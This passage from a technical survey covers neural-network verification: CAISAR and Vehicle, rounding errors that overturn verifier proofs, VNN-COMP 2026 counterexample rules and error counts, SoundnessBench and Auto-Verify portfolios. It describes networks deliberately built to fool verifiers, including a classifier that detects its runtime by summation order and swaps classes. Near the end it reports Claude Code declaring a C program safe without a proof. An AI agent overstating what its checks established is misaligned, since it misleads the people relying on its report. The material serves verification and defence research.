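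CAISAR can send properties to nine tools. Six are specialised: α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, Marabou, nnenum, AIMOS and SAVer. The other three, CVC5, Z3 and Alt-Ergo, are general solvers for logical formulas.

### What happened when CAISAR ran several verifiers

Alberti and colleagues tested CAISAR on the ten ACAS Xu properties, using one network per property. They wrote every property twice, once with the usual rescaled numbers and once in the original units, with the rescaling included in the specification. The table shows how many properties each tool settled.

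| Tool | Rescaled numbers | Original units |
|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 10 | 7 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 2 |
| Marabou | 7 | 0 |
| maraboupy | 8 (1 wrong) | 4 (all wrong) |

Moving the rescaling into the network clearly made some results worse. PyRAT timed out on four properties that it could prove in the usual form. One likely reason is that CAISAR handles each input separately, while verifiers work best on whole arrays. Marabou failed on every property in original units because it does not support Concat, an operator that CAISAR uses to join values. nnenum crashed three times because of a known bug in its ONNX reader.

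Maraboupy, the Python version of Marabou, reported counterexamples to properties that hold, and in one case it contradicted Marabou on the same query. Alberti and colleagues suspect that number precision contributed to this contradiction, because CAISAR writes 64-bit numbers while the ACAS Xu networks use 32-bit ones. They reported the inconsistency to Marabou's developers. Sending one specification to four tools slowed some of them down, but it was useful because someone who had used only maraboupy might have looked for a fault in the network.

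The experiments with several networks were less successful. For a property about two networks in sequence, PyRAT and nnenum ran out of time after an hour. Maraboupy reported that the property fails, but that result needs checking, given its other answers. For the property that compares two networks, every verifier timed out. CAISAR can express these properties, but nobody has yet shown that it makes them practical to prove.

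CAISAR also translates support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, into neural networks so that ordinary verifiers can read them. On ten robustness queries, PyRAT, run through CAISAR, gave the same answers as SAVer, a verifier made for support vector machines. PyRAT took about 20 seconds per query, while SAVer took less than a tenth of a second. But SAVer can verify only robustness, and its development seems to have stopped.

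### Choosing between the two

| | Vehicle | CAISAR |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiers | Marabou | nine tools, including Marabou |
| Array sizes | part of the type | separate conditions |
| Input rescaling | solved and moved into the query | added to the network |
| Training | yes | no |
| Theorem provers | Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL, Imandra | none |

The published comparisons are partly out of date. Daggitt and colleagues write that a property in CAISAR or DNNV can use only one network, and only once, and that specifications generally cannot include rescaling. They cite a 2022 paper for CAISAR, but the CAISAR examples that Alberti and colleagues published in 2025 include both rescaling and properties with more than one network application.

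Vehicle's language is more expressive than CAISAR's in other ways. Its functions can take other functions as arguments, and its types catch mistakes in array sizes. CAISAR is more useful for checking a result with a second verifier. Vehicle's move to VNN-LIB 2.0 should make it easier to connect more verifiers, but its 2026 case study still used Marabou.

There is some evidence of use beyond the papers' own examples. CAISAR's developers report work on two French industrial projects, DeepGreen and Confiance.ai, though some of its industrial cases are not public. Vehicle's main case studies come from its own developers. Both languages also need a property that someone can write down, and for images and text there is often no such property beyond local robustness.

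### Does another layer add another place for error?

A mistake in the compiler can turn the right property into the wrong query. A misprint in the 2022 Vehicle paper illustrates the risk. Some intermediate steps give the range for a reading as 3.25 ≤ p ≤ −3.25, which no number satisfies. The paper's final queries have the correct signs, but if a compiler made the same mistake, every query would be unsat and every controller would appear safe.

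Vehicle's developers reply, first, that people make such mistakes too, and that without a compiler people must translate each property by hand for every tool. This seems right for the car example, where the queries contain the numbers 2.75 and 5.25, which do not appear in the requirement.

The second reply is that developers can check a compiler once and rely on it afterwards, whereas hand-written queries need checking every time. By 2025, Daggitt and colleagues had used Agda to prove that Vehicle's translations to loss functions and verifier queries preserve the meaning of the specification. These proofs concern a formal model of the core language, so for now users still have to trust Vehicle itself, a large Haskell program. The proofs also do not cover the export to theorem provers. The 2026 paper argues that this export is correct, but it assumes that the type checker and other parts of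 the program have no faults. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey leave a fully formal proof of their newer VNN-LIB algorithm to future work.

CAISAR's ACAS Xu experiment provides a more limited check. Wherever PyRAT and nnenum settled both versions of a property, they gave the same answer to both. A serious translation mistake is therefore unlikely in those nine cases, but mistakes are still possible in other kinds of property.

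Another option is to keep everything inside one theorem prover. The 2026 Vehicle paper rejects this as impractical, partly because the widely used training library PyTorch has about 3,500 operators, while earlier attempts to verify networks inside provers supported only three. It also says that no prover the team knew of could connect to such libraries for training. *TorchLean* weakens the second objection by offering PyTorch-style layers, automatic differentiation and optimisers inside the prover Lean, but users of Rocq or Isabelle/HOL would have to build their own version.

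Checkable proofs from the verifiers would also reduce how much users have to trust. Marabou can already produce a proof for an unsat answer, and researchers have written a checker for such proofs in Imandra. Vehicle's developers want to import these proofs into the theorem prover, so that its results no longer depend on the verifier being correct. But such a proof covers only the query, so the link from the query back to the requirement in metres would still depend on Vehicle's compiler until someone finishes proving the compiler correct.

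## How counterexample checks and soundness tests handle verifiers that disagree

When CAISAR sent one query to Marabou and to Marabou's Python version, the two returned opposite answers, and CAISAR's developers suspected a difference in number precision. Many verifiers ignore the rounding in deployed networks, so an unsat answer that is correct in exact arithmetic can be wrong for the deployed network.

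The rounding depends on the order of operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, the next number after 1 is about 1.00000012. Suppose a network's output is the sum of 1, 0.00000005 and 0.00000005:

- Adding from left to right gives 1, because 1.00000005 rounds back to 1 both times.
- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0000001, and 1.0000001 rounds up to 1.00000012.

The query "is the output greater than 1?" is unsat for the first program and sat for the second. Software libraries choose the order of additions mainly for speed, and the best order differs between processors. The ONNX file does not specify the order. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX's documentation describes convolution, which adds up many products, in a single sentence without a formula.

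### How often rounding can overturn a proof

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for images that break a property the verifier had declared proved. They trained two small image classifiers, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and verified local robustness with MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They then ran the same networks with five implementations of convolution in PyTorch, two for ordinary processors and three for graphics processors. Their search had three steps:

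1. Dim a test image until the verifier only just declares the network robust around it. Dimming it by a further ten-millionth would change the verdict.
2. Use the verifier to find the allowed image that comes closest to changing the network's answer.
3. Add random changes of at most 0.0000002 to that image, staying within the allowed region, and keep those that bring the network closer to a wrong answer.

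Jia and Rinard prove that images suitable for the first step exist for practically any classifier. The correct class's smallest lead over the other classes within the allowed region changes continuously as the central image changes, so for some central images it is above zero but as small as one likes. Rounding errors can then be larger than the lead.

The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases (32 images from each of two datasets, with five implementations). Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, gave a wrong answer in 32 of its 64 cases, while matrix multiplication on the same graphics processor did so in 8. The weights and the verifier's verdicts were the same for both, so a robustness proof can fail when someone switches to a faster library routine.

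Jia and Rinard moved each image to the edge of what the verifier would accept, so these numbers are not error rates for ordinary images. Some of the 238 failures occurred because the verifier ran out of time during the search, so the failures don't show that the other verdicts were safe.

Looser bounds gave some protection against rounding errors. CROWN, an incomplete verifier based on bound propagation, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but was inconclusive on all of the dimmed ones, where rounding mattered.

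### Networks built to mislead a verifier

That protection disappears if an attacker can design the network. Jia and Rinard built one with two output scores. The first comes from a ReLU whose exact value is 0 for every allowed input, and the second is always 0.0000001. In exact arithmetic the second class always wins, and CROWN proves this. In practice, rounding can lift the first score above 0.0000001 and change the answer. Jia and Rinard found inputs that trigger this error in all five implementations. They also describe how to rescale the scores to make the tiny constant look less suspicious. This matters to anyone who uses a verifier to vet networks from untrusted suppliers.

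Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) stress in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* that a complete verifier's guarantee assumes that the network uses arbitrary-precision arithmetic and that the verifier is reliable. They exploited the verifier's rounding errors to build networks whose actual robustness differs from what the verifier computes. Their attack targets the numerical solver inside the verifier, so it does not affect bound propagation that accounts for its own rounding.

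A 2025 attack does affect such verifiers, because it exploits the difference between the exact network and its deployment. A malicious classifier can behave normally in most environments but swap its two classes in one of them. The sum from the start of this section shows how a network could detect its environment. Suppose a neuron subtracts 1 from the sum and activates only if the result is above 0.00000011. The exact result is 0.0000001, so a verifier with tight bounds on the exact value can prove that the neuron is never active. Adding from left to right gives 0, which also leaves the neuron inactive. Only a program that adds the small numbers first gets 0.00000012, which activates the neuron and whatever behaviour the attacker has attached to it.

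### Ways to make the verdict cover the running network

Cordeiro and colleagues see two acceptable solutions: verify the program that people run, or prove that guarantees about the idealised network extend to it. Jia and Rinard discuss the practical options.

One shortcut is to verify a slightly larger region than the claim covers, for example changes of up to 0.1 when the claim covers only changes of up to 0.09999. This probably helps with ordinary networks, but it isn't a guarantee, because an attacker can scale a network's scores to enlarge the effect of rounding.

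Exact arithmetic would remove the verifier's rounding errors, but the result would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that offers exact arithmetic.

A verifier can instead round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, far enough to cover the errors of the program that runs the network. This takes less computation, but how far the bounds must move depends on that program. Jia and Rinard therefore ask developers to state which implementations their proofs cover. PyRAT's developers do this in part by describing their verifier as sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU, but in the 2026 competition it ran on a machine with a GPU.

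The last option is to change the network so that rounding errors no longer affect its results. Suppose all activations are multiples of 0.5 and all weights are multiples of 0.25. Every exact sum of their products is a multiple of 0.125. If a program's total error is always below 0.0625, rounding its result to the nearest multiple of 0.125 recovers the exact value, so a computed 0.41 becomes 0.375. Every implementation within that error bound then gives the same answer. However, the network is limited to these coarser numbers, and Jia and Rinard note that there had been little research on training and verifying such networks.

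### How VNN-COMP checks a counterexample

The correct answer is usually unknown, so when tools disagree, the competition's organisers put the burden of proof on the tool that answers sat, which has to supply a counterexample. In 2025, some tools left out the network's output or gave one that differed from the organisers' calculation. Kaulen and colleagues report that the organisers therefore ignored all submitted outputs and recomputed them from the inputs.

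Earlier competitions allowed a counterexample to violate the query's constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem, because a query that is unsat as written can become sat once its constraints are relaxed. One tool could then prove the property while another reported a counterexample, and both would count as correct.

Under the 2026 rule, a counterexample's input must meet its limits exactly. The organisers compute the output on a CPU with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, a program that runs ONNX files. If the output also meets its limits exactly, the counterexample is correct. If the output misses them by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample goes into a separate class, "correct with tolerance".

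The small example network computes the distance between two inputs from 0 to 1, so the query "can y be greater than 1?" is unsat. The rule treats three possible counterexamples as follows:

| Input | Output | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| (1.0001, 0) | 1.0001 | rejected, because the first input is above 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | correct with tolerance |
| (0.9, 0) | 0.9 | rejected, because the output is too low |

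With an input tolerance of 0.0001, the first row would have counted as a full counterexample. The second row now earns full points even though the property holds, but it does not count as evidence against other tools, so tools that answered unsat keep their points too. This probably happened with the cruise-control query on which α,β-CROWN and two other tools gave opposite answers without losing points.

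Anyone reusing the competition's results needs the class of each counterexample as well as the verdict. A "sat" with tolerance means the network comes within 0.0001 of breaking the property, which is not a refutation.

Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, since ONNX Runtime also rounds. In the earlier example of a network that adds 1 to its input and then subtracts 1, rounding creates counterexamples that do not exist in exact arithmetic. If a tool submitted such a counterexample, the counterexample would pass the check, and every tool that had answered unsat would lose points. This would be unfair if the query used the type "real", which permits verifiers to ignore rounding.

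Fixing the software version makes most borderline decisions repeatable, but perhaps not all. Each team chose from several machines, and the organisers run the check on the chosen machine's processor, so two tools that submit the same borderline input could in principle get different results.

### Finding false proofs when nobody knows the answer

The counterexample check catches a wrong unsat answer only if another tool finds a counterexample. The vision transformer benchmark omits almost all queries for which its developers could find counterexamples by projected gradient descent (PGD), a search that repeatedly moves an input in the direction that most increases the violation. They warn that the remaining 200 queries may therefore not reveal unsound verifiers.

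In 2026, α,β-CROWN answered unsat on 123 of these queries and vibecheck on 111. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales that finished tenth overall, answered unsat on all 200 and received the top score. But on a benchmark of CIFAR-100 image classifiers, ACT proved only 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT may have a much better method for transformers, or some of its 200 answers may be wrong, and the scores are the same in either case.

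*Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) identifies this lack of known answers as a crucial limitation of existing benchmarks. This limitation led the α,β-CROWN team to propose SoundnessBench, in which some queries contain planted counterexamples designed to be hard for PGD to find.

A counterexample can be hard to find even in a network with one input. Suppose the output is 0 for all inputs between 0 and 1, except for a narrow spike between 0.7 and 0.701, where it rises to 2. The query "can the output be greater than 1?" is sat. But PGD follows the slope of the output, which is zero outside the spike, so a search that starts there never moves. A sound verifier can return "unknown" or find the spike by splitting the input range, but it must not return unsat.

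The 2026 version of SoundnessBench has 60 queries on two networks, one with a plain sequence of layers and one with residual connections. Both use only common operators, so tools are less likely to fail because they cannot read the file. These were the results:

| Tool | Accepted unsat | Accepted sat | Wrong or invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
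| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Since five tools have exactly 14 accepted unsat answers, the other 46 queries very likely have counterexamples. All nine errors would then fall on those 46, with the tool either declaring a false property proved or answering sat with an invalid counterexample. α,β-CROWN's only error in the whole competition came on the benchmark its own team had proposed. Without that error, the tool would have placed first there.

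Under the competition's rules, hiding the counterexamples lets a false unsat answer earn points if no tool finds the counterexample, even though the benchmark's creators know the answer is wrong. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using these known answers in future scoring.

### Networks made from logic puzzles

SAT ReLU, a benchmark by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, has 100 queries with known answers. Each starts as a random logical formula that Manino knows is satisfiable (50 queries) or unsatisfiable (50 queries). The formula has between 2 and 100 true-or-false variables and joins clauses such as "a or b or not c" with "and". Manino encodes it as a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one input for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false.

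The idea also works with two variables. Take four clauses: "a or b", "not a or not b", "a or not b" and "not a or b". Each combination of true and false breaks one of them, so the formula is unsatisfiable. A network of the kind Manino describes can be built like this:

1. Each clause gets a ReLU that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For "a or b" this is ReLU(1 − a − b).
2. The first output, y1, is 1 minus the sum of these ReLUs. It reaches 1 only if no clause is broken.
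3. Each variable gets two more ReLUs, which together compute its distance from the nearer of 0 and 1. For a between 0 and 1 this is ReLU(a) − 2·ReLU(a − 0.5).
4. The second output, y2, is the sum of these distances.

The query covers inputs between 0 and 1 with y1 at least 1 and y2 at most 0. Without the condition on y2, it would wrongly accept a = b = 0.5 as satisfying the formula, because all four clause ReLUs output 0 and y1 is 1. y2 is also 1 there, so the condition excludes this input.

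α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 queries correctly. CORA proved all 50 unsatisfiable cases and made one error, which must therefore have been on a satisfiable formula. SuperSimple made 14 errors, all of its errors in the competition. Rounding is a possible cause, because in this construction a satisfying input gives exactly y1 = 1 and y2 = 0. If rounding made a verifier's upper bound for y1 even slightly too low, it would "prove" that no such input exists. Ladner and colleagues do not give the actual cause.

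SAT ReLU is good at exposing mistakes in basic reasoning about ReLUs. It is a weak test of how verifiers handle convolutions, transformers or sine functions, where their code may contain different bugs.

ACT uses another kind of test that needs no known answers. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether each activation lies within the verifier's computed bounds. In the small example network, x1 − x2 ranges from −1 to 1. If faulty code computed a range from 0 to 1, the input (0.3, 0.8) would expose the error because the value there is −0.5. This test can catch a wrong bound even when the final answer is right, but it can also miss one because it tries only some inputs.

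### Reading the 2026 error counts

Ladner and colleagues give one count per tool for "incorrect results" and missing counterexamples combined:

| Tool | Errors | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 on safenlp |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safenlp 86, SoundnessBench 8 |
| nnenum | 58 | safenlp 54, three other benchmarks 4 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | distribution shifts 7, ACAS Xu 3 |
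| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN (image generators) |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five tools had none. This table is not a reliable ranking of the tools' soundness, because a false proof and a badly written counterexample file count the same.

Agate's total mostly reflects the second problem. Its developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug in its counterexample post-processing made the counterexamples invalid. The results fit this explanation. Across the whole competition, the organisers accepted 254 of Agate's unsat answers but none of its sat answers. On safenlp, a set of sentence classifiers, other tools found counterexamples for 662 queries, and Agate had 661 errors. On ACAS Xu, the numbers were 47 and 46.

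The bug does not seem to explain all of Agate's errors. On three benchmarks, Agate had more errors than there were queries that α,β-CROWN left unproved, so at least 14 of its errors must be sat answers to queries that α,β-CROWN had proved unsat. Shriver writes only that the bug contributed to the poor result. He has since fixed it and improved the tests. His earlier framework, DNNV, ran the network on every counterexample before reporting it, and the same step in Agate would have revealed the problem before the competition.

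NeuralSAT's 86 errors on safenlp are harder to interpret. At least 58 of them concern queries with real counterexamples, because the tool proved all but 28 of the properties that hold. NeuralSAT may have missed those counterexamples and answered unsat, or it may have found them and reported them inaccurately. The new input rule could have contributed, though this is only a guess. The allowed inputs in safenlp form small boxes, and rounding can push a point on the edge of a box slightly outside it. The 2025 and 2026 reports also list the same version of NeuralSAT's code. The organisers have published the result files for each query, so someone could check this explanation.

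A low count of penalised answers can also mislead, as with SobolBox. Its unsat answers are based on sampling and are not proofs, yet the organisers accepted 204 of them and penalised only two of its answers of any kind. On the cGAN benchmark, it apparently earned points for answering unsat on a query that α,β-CROWN could not settle.

### Proofs that another program can check

An unsat answer would be easier to trust if it came with a proof certificate, a file that lets a separate program confirm the answer without repeating the search. For the small example network, the certificate could record the split on the sign of x1 − x2 and a short calculation for each case. If x1 − x2 is at least 0, then y equals x1 − x2, and a counterexample would have to satisfy three inequalities:

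- x1 ≤ 1
- −x2 ≤ 0
- −x1 + x2 < −1

The third is "y is greater than 1" with the signs reversed. Adding all three gives 0 < 0, which is false, so this case contains no counterexample. The other case works the same way with x1 and x2 swapped.

The certificate only has to list the split and, for each case, the number by which to multiply each inequality before adding them. Here all these numbers are 1. The checker then confirms that:

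1. the cases together cover every allowed input;
2. the inequalities in each case follow from the network and the query;
3. none of the multipliers is negative, and the weighted sum is a contradiction.

Finding the right splits and multipliers can take a verifier hours, but the checker only has to do arithmetic. It can use exact fractions, so rounding errors in the verifier's search don't matter as long as the final numbers pass the check. The checker can also be a much smaller program than the verifier, which makes it easier to inspect or prove correct.

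To produce a certificate, the verifier has to save information it would otherwise discard. The certificate needs an entry for every case, so a proof that splits 20 ReLUs in every combination needs 1,048,576 entries. Fast verifiers also rely on approximate arithmetic on graphics processors. If their numbers nearly give a contradiction but fail in exact arithmetic, the verifier has to repair that part of the proof.

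Like Marabou, NeuralSAT can produce such proofs, and its developers have published a method for generating and checking them. If the competition required proofs now, it would exclude entries that cannot produce them. It would also need a common proof format, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* notes that version 1.0's failure to define what a query means had held back work on certificates.

A certificate for exact arithmetic would catch false proofs about the network as written, including those no other tool can refute. ACT could then show whether its 200 unsat answers on the vision transformers are correct. The certificate would not protect against the rounding differences that Jia and Rinard exploited, because the deployed network could still compute slightly different values.

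## How Auto-Verify installs, tunes and combines several verifiers

The main reason to install more than one verifier is that a sound verifier can fail to answer a query that another settles in seconds. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) measures how far the leading tools overlap, and *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) gives the full results.

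The team ran eight complete verifiers, five on CPUs and three on GPUs, with default settings and up to an hour per query. They took 79 image classifiers from the verification literature, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10, and tested each network's local robustness on 100 images. In the main analysis, each pixel could change by up to 0.012. The study used about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

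The table shows the CPU tools' results on the ReLU networks, with 2,500 queries per dataset. "Only" counts the queries that a tool solved and none of the other four did, which König calls the tool's marginal contribution.

| Verifier | MNIST: solved | Only | Shapley value | CIFAR-10: solved | Only | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 16 | 618 | 841 | 31 | 330 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 18 | 600 | 76 | 8 | 28 |
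| Marabou | 1,001 | 20 | 312 | 400 | 0 | 117 |
| Neurify | 871 | 26 | 265 | 915 | 119 | 411 |
| BaBSB | 358 | 23 | 118 | 307 | 0 | 86 |

On MNIST, Neurify solved fewer than half as many queries as VeriNet, but it solved the most queries that no other tool could solve. On CIFAR-10, Neurify solved the most queries overall, while nnenum, which was nearly the best on MNIST, solved almost none. No CIFAR-10 query was solved by all five tools.

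### Sharing the credit between tools

Marginal contribution can understate a tool's value. If two tools solve the same queries and no other tool solves them, each has a marginal contribution of 0, although removing both would lose all of those queries. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging what a tool adds to a collection over every possible order of adding the tools.

Suppose tool A solves 60 queries, tool B solves 50, and together they solve 80. If A comes first, it adds 60 and B adds 20. If B comes first, it adds 50 and A adds 30. The Shapley values are (60 + 30)/2 = 45 for A and (20 + 50)/2 = 35 for B, which add up to 80. For n tools, the formula is

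φ(v) = (1/n!) · Σ [s(v and the tools before it) − s(the tools before it)]

where the sum covers all n! orders and s counts the queries that at least one tool in the set solves.

α,β-CROWN shows why the two measures differ. It solved 2,247 of the 2,500 MNIST queries, the most of the three GPU tools, and had the highest Shapley value, 966. Its marginal contribution was 0, because BaDNB or MN-BaB also solved every one of those queries. On CIFAR-10, BaDNB was well ahead, with 2,332 solved queries against 1,828 for α,β-CROWN.

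Some of these differences come from the software rather than the algorithms. Most of the MNIST queries that Neurify missed involved networks whose inputs have three dimensions, and Neurify accepts only two or four. On CIFAR-10, most of the CPU tools' failures were errors about the network's structure. The study also counted a query as solved whenever a tool returned sat or unsat, so a false unsat on a hard query that no other tool solved would look like a success.

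König also compared the tools at equal rental cost. A GPU machine cost 46.9 times as much to rent as a CPU machine, so the GPU tools got about 77 seconds per query instead of an hour. With this shorter limit, α,β-CROWN lost only two of its 2,247 MNIST answers. Marabou, a CPU tool, still had the largest marginal contribution of all eight tools on the MNIST ReLU networks across nine limits on the pixel change.

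### Does this still hold?

König's team chose tools that did well in the 2021 and 2022 competitions or that DNNV supported, so the findings describe tools of that generation. The 2022 competition results differed from the team's findings. When König reanalysed them, α,β-CROWN dominated the other GPU tools, although Marabou solved 36 queries on convolutional and residual networks that no other tool did. König attributes the difference mainly to the competition's use of only 17 networks for local robustness. The competing teams' tuning for each benchmark probably mattered too.

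In the 2026 competition, a second tool could add even less. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the regular track, so the other twelve entries together could add at most 209. As many as 77 of those come from ACT's unconfirmed answers on the vision-transformer benchmark. Someone could calculate current marginal contributions from the result files that Ladner and colleagues published.

For a network that resembles a competition benchmark, α,β-CROWN alone is therefore likely to solve nearly every problem that any current tool can. König's study, despite its age, is probably still the better guide for an unfamiliar network and default settings.

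### One command per verifier

*Auto-Verify* (Spek, 2023), a master's thesis at Leiden University, presents a framework for installing and running several verifiers. The framework initially supported α,β-CROWN, nnenum, VeriNet and Oval-BaB, the framework that includes BaDNB.

The command `auto-verify install nnenum` downloads the nnenum verifier and gives it a separate environment with its own Python version and libraries. In a shared environment, the tools' requirements can conflict. For example, ADA Research Group's *Auto-Verify* page on GitHub recommends running the framework in Python 3.10. auto_LiRPA's *Installation* page requires Python 3.11 or later for the library at the core of α,β-CROWN, so one environment cannot meet both.

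After installation, one line of Python runs a query:

```
Nnenum().verify_property("distance.onnx", "query.vnnlib")
```

The user can switch to α,β-CROWN by replacing `Nnenum` with `AbCrown`. Auto-Verify converts any settings to the verifier's format, builds the command, runs it in the right environment and reads the output. It returns SAT, UNSAT, TIMEOUT or ERR, along with the running time and any counterexample the verifier supplies. To add another verifier, a developer writes three functions that convert its settings, build its command and read its result.

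Auto-Verify can be this simple because its verifiers already read ONNX and VNN-LIB. Unlike DNNV, it does not rewrite the network or the query, so the user gets an error if a verifier cannot process the network.

Version 1.0.0, from November 2025, added SDP-CROWN, which handles limits on the overall (Euclidean) size of a change to the input. Users can also request an exact version of a verifier by its commit hash, which identifies one state of the code. This helps with reproducibility, but if the user gives a shortened hash that the installer cannot resolve, Auto-Verify installs its default version instead. Anyone who wants to repeat an experiment should therefore record the hash that `auto-verify list --verbose` shows. According to the ADA Research Group's *Auto-Verify* documentation, the developers have tested the framework only on Linux.

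### Choosing settings and building a portfolio

Verifiers have many settings, such as the order in which they split a query. Auto-Verify can tune 14 for α,β-CROWN, 24 for nnenum, 25 for VeriNet and 40 for Oval-BaB. It uses SMAC, a general tuning program, which runs the verifier with some settings, records how well it performs and fits a model that predicts which untried settings look promising.

Spek had to work out many of the permitted values for the verifiers' settings because the developers had not fully documented them. With settings drawn at random from the resulting lists, α,β-CROWN crashed in 30% of trials on MNIST.

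No single choice of settings suits every query, so Auto-Verify can also build a portfolio, a set of verifiers that run at the same time. It uses an algorithm called Hydra, which adds one member at a time and judges each candidate by how much it improves the existing set. A timeout counts as ten times the limit, or 3,000 seconds for a limit of 300. Suppose the current portfolio solves query 1 in 10 seconds and times out on query 2, and there are two candidates:

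| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Total alone | Total with the portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 1 s | timeout | 3,001 s | 3,001 s |
| Candidate B | timeout | 100 s | 3,100 s | 110 s |

A is slightly better alone, but Hydra adds B because it covers the query that the portfolio could not solve.

When the portfolio runs, Auto-Verify divides the machine's processors among its members and stops them all as soon as one returns sat or unsat. This saves time, but a false unsat from any member can become the portfolio's result. Letting every member finish and comparing their results would catch some of these errors, but would lose the speed the portfolio is meant to provide.

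### What the portfolios gained

Spek tested the portfolios on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers and on 32 "two-level lattice" (TLL) networks, whose structure makes them easier to verify. Each portfolio and each single verifier could use the whole machine (32 processor cores and two GPUs), so the portfolios had no extra hardware. α,β-CROWN was the best single tool on all three benchmarks. The table gives total running times, with the number of unsolved queries in brackets.

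| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN alone | Portfolio, default settings | Portfolio, tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2,500 queries | 15.3 h (99) | 10.3 h (92) | 11.1 h (104) |
| CIFAR-10, 3,300 queries | 46.7 h (482) | 42.5 h (430) | 73.9 h (808) |
| TLL, 32 queries | 1.73 h (10) | 1.72 h (10) | 1.71 h (10) |

The default portfolio was 1.5 times as fast as α,β-CROWN on MNIST and 1.1 times as fast on CIFAR-10. On TLL, even the tuned portfolio gained less than 1%. Most of the MNIST gain came from easy queries. nnenum's median time there was 2.6 seconds, against 9.4 for α,β-CROWN, and it was the fastest member on about 90% of the solved queries. But nnenum alone left 141 queries unsolved, so the portfolio still needed the other verifiers for the harder queries.

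Tuning made the MNIST and CIFAR-10 portfolios worse. Hydra had 24 hours per benchmark, but one pass through the CIFAR-10 queries with α,β-CROWN takes almost twice that. Hydra therefore had to evaluate settings on a sample of very different queries, and Spek suspects this led to poor choices. For MNIST, Hydra left α,β-CROWN out of the tuned portfolio. The tuned CIFAR-10 portfolio ended in an error on 24.5% of queries, compared with 13% for the default one.

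This result was obtained with little computing time and fragile software, and more computing time might change it. Spek cites earlier work by König and colleagues, who reduced CPU time by factors of 1.6 to 10.3 by tuning the solver inside older verifiers and combining the resulting configurations. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Kaulen and Hoos on configuring α,β-CROWN automatically.

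### Licences, hardware and expert settings

A shared query language does not give anyone the right or the means to run a verifier. Many tools call the commercial solver Gurobi or run inside MATLAB, a commercial environment for numerical computing. These are the requirements of the 2026 entries, with each tool's place in the regular track:

| Licence | Tools |
|---|---|
| No outside licence | n2v (8th), SuperSimple (9th), SobolBox (12th), Agate (13th) |
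| Gurobi, optional or only for some benchmarks | α,β-CROWN (1st), ACT (10th), nnenum (11th) |
| Gurobi | vibecheck (2nd), NeuralSAT (4th), Bright (7th) |
| MATLAB | NNV (5th), CORA (6th) |
| Closed source, free for academic research | PyRAT (3rd) |

The competition report's summary table lists no licence for vibecheck, Bright or nnenum, but their teams mention Gurobi in their descriptions. The top seven tools all depend on commercial or closed software for at least some queries. The best entry that needs no such software, n2v, solved 1,677 queries, about half as many as α,β-CROWN.

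Vehicle builds on verifiers, and its developers keep a list of those they might support. For each one, they note whether it has automated tests, declares its dependencies and needs proprietary software.

Hardware is another constraint. The competition offered cloud machines of equal cost, and ten of the 13 entries used one with a 24-gigabyte GPU. The other three (nnenum, SobolBox and SuperSimple) used 64 processor cores and no GPU, and none finished above ninth. Spek's GPUs had 11 gigabytes each, and large networks quickly exhausted that memory. Repeating a published run on a smaller machine may therefore end in a crash or a timeout where the original run found an answer.

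According to Spek, three of the four original Auto-Verify tools used different settings for each competition benchmark, and α,β-CROWN sometimes used several within one benchmark. A user with a new network has no such expert settings to start from. The competition organisers list less tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

### Installation scripts and a local copy of the competition

VNN-COMP's mandatory scripts have made installation easier because they must work without manual steps and acquire any licences the tool needs. Most entries also state the exact commit. The scripts cover 13 verifiers, compared with five in Auto-Verify. However, the teams wrote them for the competition's machines, and users must still be entitled to the licences.

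In 2026, the organisers also published their evaluation platform. A research group can install it on its own server and run the competition's procedure in a Docker container instead of on a rented cloud machine. The organisers mainly want teams to be able to test their entries without using up the competition's budget, but the platform should also help outsiders repeat a result, since it supplies the procedure that connects the scripts to the benchmarks. Repeating the full regular track could take a long time, because its time limits add up to 132 hours per tool.

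Verifiers for ordinary software are easier to find and run. *FM Meets AI*, by Beyer, Lemberger and Wachowitz, describes FM-Tools, a community catalogue of more than 60 verifiers and 20 test generators that the competitions SV-COMP and Test-Comp already use. Each tool's structured entry lists details such as its maintainers and versions, and a companion program, fm-weck, installs and runs the tools in containers. AI agents can also use the catalogue. When Beyer and colleagues asked Claude Code to check a C program for memory errors, it ran some tests and a static analyser and declared the program safe. With access to the catalogue, it looked up the competition ranking, selected a suitable verifier and obtained a proof. VNN-COMP publishes much of the same information about neural-network verifiers, but spreads it over a yearly report and many repositories.

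### Use by other groups

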